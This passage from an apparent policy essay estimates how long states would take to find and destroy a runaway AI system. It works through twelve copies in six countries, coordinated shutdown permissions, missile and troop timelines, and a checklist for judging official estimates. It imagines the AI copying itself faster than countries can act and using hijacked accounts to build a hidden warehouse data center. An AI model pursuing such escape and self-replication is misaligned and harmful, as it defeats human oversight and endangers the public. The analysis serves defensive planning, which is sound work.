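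The attacker's statements are no substitute. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the first drones, and Iranian state media said the missiles had destroyed it. Amazon was still promising its Bahraini customers an update in early 2027.

### Twelve copies in six countries

The last system has twelve copies at four cloud providers in six countries. The fastest suitable responders are the providers' own staff, acting on requests or court orders in each country. Police or soldiers would go only where a provider refused.

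| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 A | 48 D | 216 D |
| Identify | 48 A | 240 D | 2,160 A |
| Approve | 12 A | 96 A | 192 D |
| Launch | 1 A | 4 A | 24 A |
| Travel | 0 A | 0 A | 24 A |
| **Time to impact** | **62** | **388** | **2,616** |
| Confirm | 24 A | 240 A | No end |
| **Total** | **86** | **628** | **No end** |

The middle figure for identification is again the ten days OpenAI took to find the last saved version. This is probably too short for a search of four companies' machines. The high figure for approval is the eight days between the 2013 chemical attack in Syria and the British Parliament's vote.

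Identification again takes most of the time, 240 of 388 hours. Halving it cuts the time to impact to 268 hours, about 11 days. In the high column, the search for the last copy takes 90 days, more than 80 percent of the time to impact. This search raises the average time to impact to 1,022 hours, about 43 days.

#### The slowest country sets the date

If the providers act one at a time, the remaining copies can make new ones. Making a working copy may take less than an hour, so a shutdown that moved from country to country over several days could end with as many copies as it started with. All four providers would have to act within minutes of each other, so the shutdown could not begin until the last permission was granted.

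Waiting for several permissions makes delay much more likely. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives an example in which each of two building tests has a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36 percent, and with a third test it falls to 22 percent. If six countries decided independently, each with a 60 percent chance of deciding on time, the chance that all six would do so is 0.6⁶, or less than 5 percent. For a 60 percent chance overall, each country would need a 92 percent chance of deciding on time. Countries influence one another, so the real chance may be higher if one large state persuades the rest, or lower if they all wait for another to go first.

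A GAO example from shipbuilding is closer in scale. One milestone for a Coast Guard cutter had 57 tasks leading into it and was already five days behind schedule, yet the program's managers had identified only one risk.

Officials could also shut down five countries and leave the sixth running. This would reduce the harm at once but warn the surviving copies. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much spare capacity those copies have. In *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing several data centers in the same zone could leave Amazon with too little capacity for the work. Help Net Security reports that the Bahrain region went completely offline only in April, after the war had disrupted a second zone. A partial shutdown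 might slow the system considerably if its remaining copies have little hardware, but if they can rent more within an hour, waiting for the sixth country is probably better.

#### What a faster missile would add

Suppose one of the twelve copies is in a building that only a missile can reach. A cruise missile might take two hours to get there, while a hypersonic missile might take half an hour. The faster missile saves at most 1.5 hours out of roughly 388, or about 0.4 percent, and it saves no time if another country is still deciding. Investigators would save 16 times as much time by finding the last copy one day sooner.

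A faster missile would matter if officials had already found all the copies, had every permission and were waiting only to hit that one building, although they could achieve the same result by firing the slower missile an hour and a half earlier.

### A threat that needs six weeks of building work

None of the estimated times is short enough for a spread time of 13 minutes, and only the low estimate for the home data center is short enough for a spread time of 24 hours. The comparison changes if the threat has to move heavy objects. Suppose the system with twelve copies is using hijacked accounts to equip a warehouse in an allied country with its own servers and generators. Suppose also that after 42 days it could run there without any cloud provider.

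| Case | Middle time to impact | High time to impact | Compared with 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home data center | 3 days | 17 days | In time in both columns |
| Rival state | 12 days | 48 days | Up to 6 days late |
| Twelve copies | 16 days | 109 days | Up to 67 days late |

Slower forces can now be useful too. Soldiers could occupy the warehouse and turn away deliveries while engineers removed the servers. In the middle column, officials have found the copies and obtained every permission by day 16. The next table gives the day each force would arrive if it waited for those permissions, and the day it would arrive if it started to prepare and move on day 2, when someone first noticed the attack.

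| Force | Days needed | Ordered on day 16 | Started on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne brigade | 7 D | Day 23 | Day 16 |
| NATO reaction force | 10 D, plus 5 A for travel | Day 31 | Day 17 |
| Reservists, for a site near home | 20 D | Day 36 | Day 22 |
| Mechanized brigade by sea | 28 D | Day 44, too late | Day 30 |
| Heavy division shipped overseas, as in 1990 | 49 D | Day 65, too late | Day 51, too late |

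The airborne brigade gains only a week from the early start because it still has to wait for permission on day 16. The mechanized brigade gains two weeks and arrives in time instead of too late. But to start early, the government would have to load ships two weeks before it knew where they should go.

All of this depends on someone noticing the building work. Trucks, generators and a new grid connection are easier to see than a file transfer, but they look like what any other business might order. If officials found the warehouse on day 35 and approved action within a day, they would have six days left. Local police and the first company of paratroopers could get there in time, but the full brigade would arrive a day late.

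### A checklist for somebody else's estimate

Suppose an official tells a minister that the armed forces could destroy a runaway system's data center in four hours. These questions would help the minister judge the claim.

1. **When does the clock start?** Four hours is about the time from decision to impact in the bin Laden plans. It leaves out notice, identification and approval, which take 288 of the 294 hours in the middle estimate for the rival state.
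2. **Is every figure a best case?** If each of five steps has a one in ten chance of going that well, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. The steps are not fully independent, since an obvious attack speeds up several of them, but the official should still give a middle and a high figure.
3. **Where is the force now?** Ask for the name of the ship or base, its distance from the target, and the weapons already loaded. A ship 3,000 kilometers out of range turns the four hours into 64.
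4. **How many things have to finish before anyone can act?** Six permissions that are each likely to come on time may together be very unlikely to.
5. **Does the spread time fit the threat?** An estimate can also be too gloomy, for example if it compares a cautious response time with 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The spread time should also be the one for this particular countermeasure.
6. **Who checks the damage, and how long will that take?** If the answer is a satellite image the next morning, the official has allowed time to inspect the building but not to find out whether the system has stopped.
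7. **What happens if the longest step takes half as long?** If the official is asking for faster missiles and the longest step is identification, the money would do more good in tracing.
8. **Which figures come from a real event?** An assumed figure is acceptable if the official says so and can explain what would change it.
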